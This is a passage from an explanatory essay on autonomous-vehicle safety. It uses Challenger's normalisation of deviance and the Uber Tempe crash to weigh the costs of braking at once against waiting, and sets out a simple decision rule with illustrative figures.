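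Vaughan describes a repeated cycle in which a sign of danger appeared, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The standard loosened as the cycle repeated. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a rule against launching below 53°F turned into the remark that "lower temperatures are in the direction of badness". The night before the launch, the booster company's engineers warned about the cold but didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

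The shuttle's 24 earlier safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed, because 24 successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 12% per flight. None of those launches had been as cold. The seals' weakness had done little harm in the conditions NASA had tried, but it mattered most in colder ones. Similarly, a driving policy that has wobbled harmlessly on a thousand empty roads may still wobble dangerously in traffic.

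Vaughan found that actions she had first thought were violations were consistent with NASA's rules, as Times Higher Education reports. She had started with the common view that managers broke the rules under pressure. Her finding is the most useful part of her account because it means a company can follow its own review process every time and still gradually become unsafe.

The idea of normalisation comes from a close study of one organisation, which Vaughan studied because of a disaster. Organisations also accept many small faults that never hurt anyone, and a history of a disaster doesn't count those. Normalisation therefore describes how a dangerous fault can come to seem acceptable, but engineers can't use it to identify which of today's accepted faults is dangerous. According to an article in Astronomy, the leading explanation of the Challenger disaster until 1996 was instead groupthink,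 in which members of a group put harmony first.

It fits the Tempe crash only in part. The operator's habit of looking down fits well, because about 23 minutes before the crash she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without consequences. The NTSB calls this *automation complacency* and notes that the more rarely a system fails, the less well people monitor it. Action suppression fits poorly, because Uber chose it deliberately rather than drifting into it. Uber also had no safety division or formal safety plan, and it lacked the reviews through which NASA had persuaded itself to accept the seals. The October 2025 crashes can't count as examples until someone establishes why the cars stopped.

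The practical lesson for developers is to check each new wobble against the original standard, not one loosened by the last exception. They have a reason to accept a wobble if they have found its cause and it acts only at a standstill, but not if they know only that it has happened a thousand times without hurting anyone. The problem with the seals began with that second kind of reasoning.

### What reacting costs

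Uber had reason to worry about needless braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind, but the NTSB doesn't report how many of those followed needless braking. Electrek has published footage of an eight-car pile-up that it attributes to phantom braking in a Tesla.

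The danger of needless braking depends heavily on how long it lasts. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and the driver one second behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. If the first car brakes for only one second, the gap shrinks from 20 metres to about 10. If it brakes to a standstill, the driver behind needs a 30-metre gap but has only 20 metres, so the cars collide.

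A car can therefore start braking at once and check the hazard as it slows. If the alarm was false, it releases the brakes after a second, and at ordinary following distances the car behind has room. If the hazard is real, the car has already been braking during the second that Uber's design lost. Braking before checking would still be a bad idea if a lorry were following half a second behind.

Abrupt steering has its own risks. In one of the 37 incidents, an oncoming vehicle entered the Uber car's lane, and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car. That takeover was probably right, since a head-on collision is usually much worse. But a supervisor who swerves every time the wheel twitches risks the same kind of crash when there is no head-on collision to avoid.

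Some drivers, like the interviewee who gave up Autopilot for a month, switch a system off after repeated false alarms. How this affects their safety depends on how good the system is. Volvo's emergency braking would probably have prevented the Tempe crash or made it far less severe, so a driver who disabled a similar system after a few false alarms would lose a lot of protection. But a driver may be safer without a system that plans paths into stationary cars.

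Caution also takes up engineers' time and slows development. If a fleet reports 1,000 odd movements a day and each takes an engineer one day to replay and explain, the company needs 1,000 engineers who do nothing else. In practice it has to group similar movements and investigate a few from each group, which works only if the movements in a group share a cause. Grouping can fail, as with the cone-following planner, whose needless swerve and crash had the same cause but would probably be put in different groups.

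After the Tempe crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It resumed on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. It also removed action suppression, first shortening the delay in steps while watching for side effects. Uber reported no increase in false hard braking. The result is encouraging but comes from slow driving. At Uber's braking limit, a car can stop in about 9 metres from 25 mph, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph. A slow car therefore rarely needs to brake hard, so false alarms have fewer chances to do damage.

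### When each cost is larger

The choice that Uber's software faced, to brake now or wait, has the same form as the rule for taking over. Let *s* be the chance that the hazard is real, *M* the net harm done by waiting if it is, and *F* the expected harm of braking hard if it isn't. The car should brake at once when

s > F / (F + M)

Take a death as one unit of harm, and suppose that waiting turns one real emergency in four into a death, so *M* is 0.25. The other figures below are also invented, but they show how much depends on the traffic behind:

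| | Almost nobody behind | Lorry half a second behind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a needless hard stop causes a crash | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Average harm of that crash | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm, *F* | 0.000002 | 0.05 |
| Brake if the chance of a real hazard is above | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 6 |

On a quiet city street, almost any suspicion of a pedestrian justifies braking, and a fixed one-second delay is very hard to defend. A needless stop can do more harm on a motorway with a lorry close behind, where pedestrians are also rare. A fixed delay does not account for this difference, although a car with a rear camera or radar can measure how close the vehicle behind is.

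A full stop needs more justification than a brief slowdown, because the danger continues as long as the car stands in the lane. This matters most when the driver is unconscious or the car has no pedals, so nobody on board can cancel the stop. Developers then have to weigh where the car would stop as well as why.

Investigating a movement afterwards, unlike reacting to it at the time, puts nobody at risk. Finding the cause takes roughly the same work for a small fleet as for a large one, but the harm from missing it grows with every mile driven. Suppose a fault kills one person per billion miles. A hundred test cars driving 100 miles a day each would take about 270 years to cover that distance, while a million owners' cars driving 30 miles a day each would take 33 days. The developer of the small fleet can reasonably give a rare, mild wobble the lowest priority, but has to investigate it before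 selling the same software to a million people.
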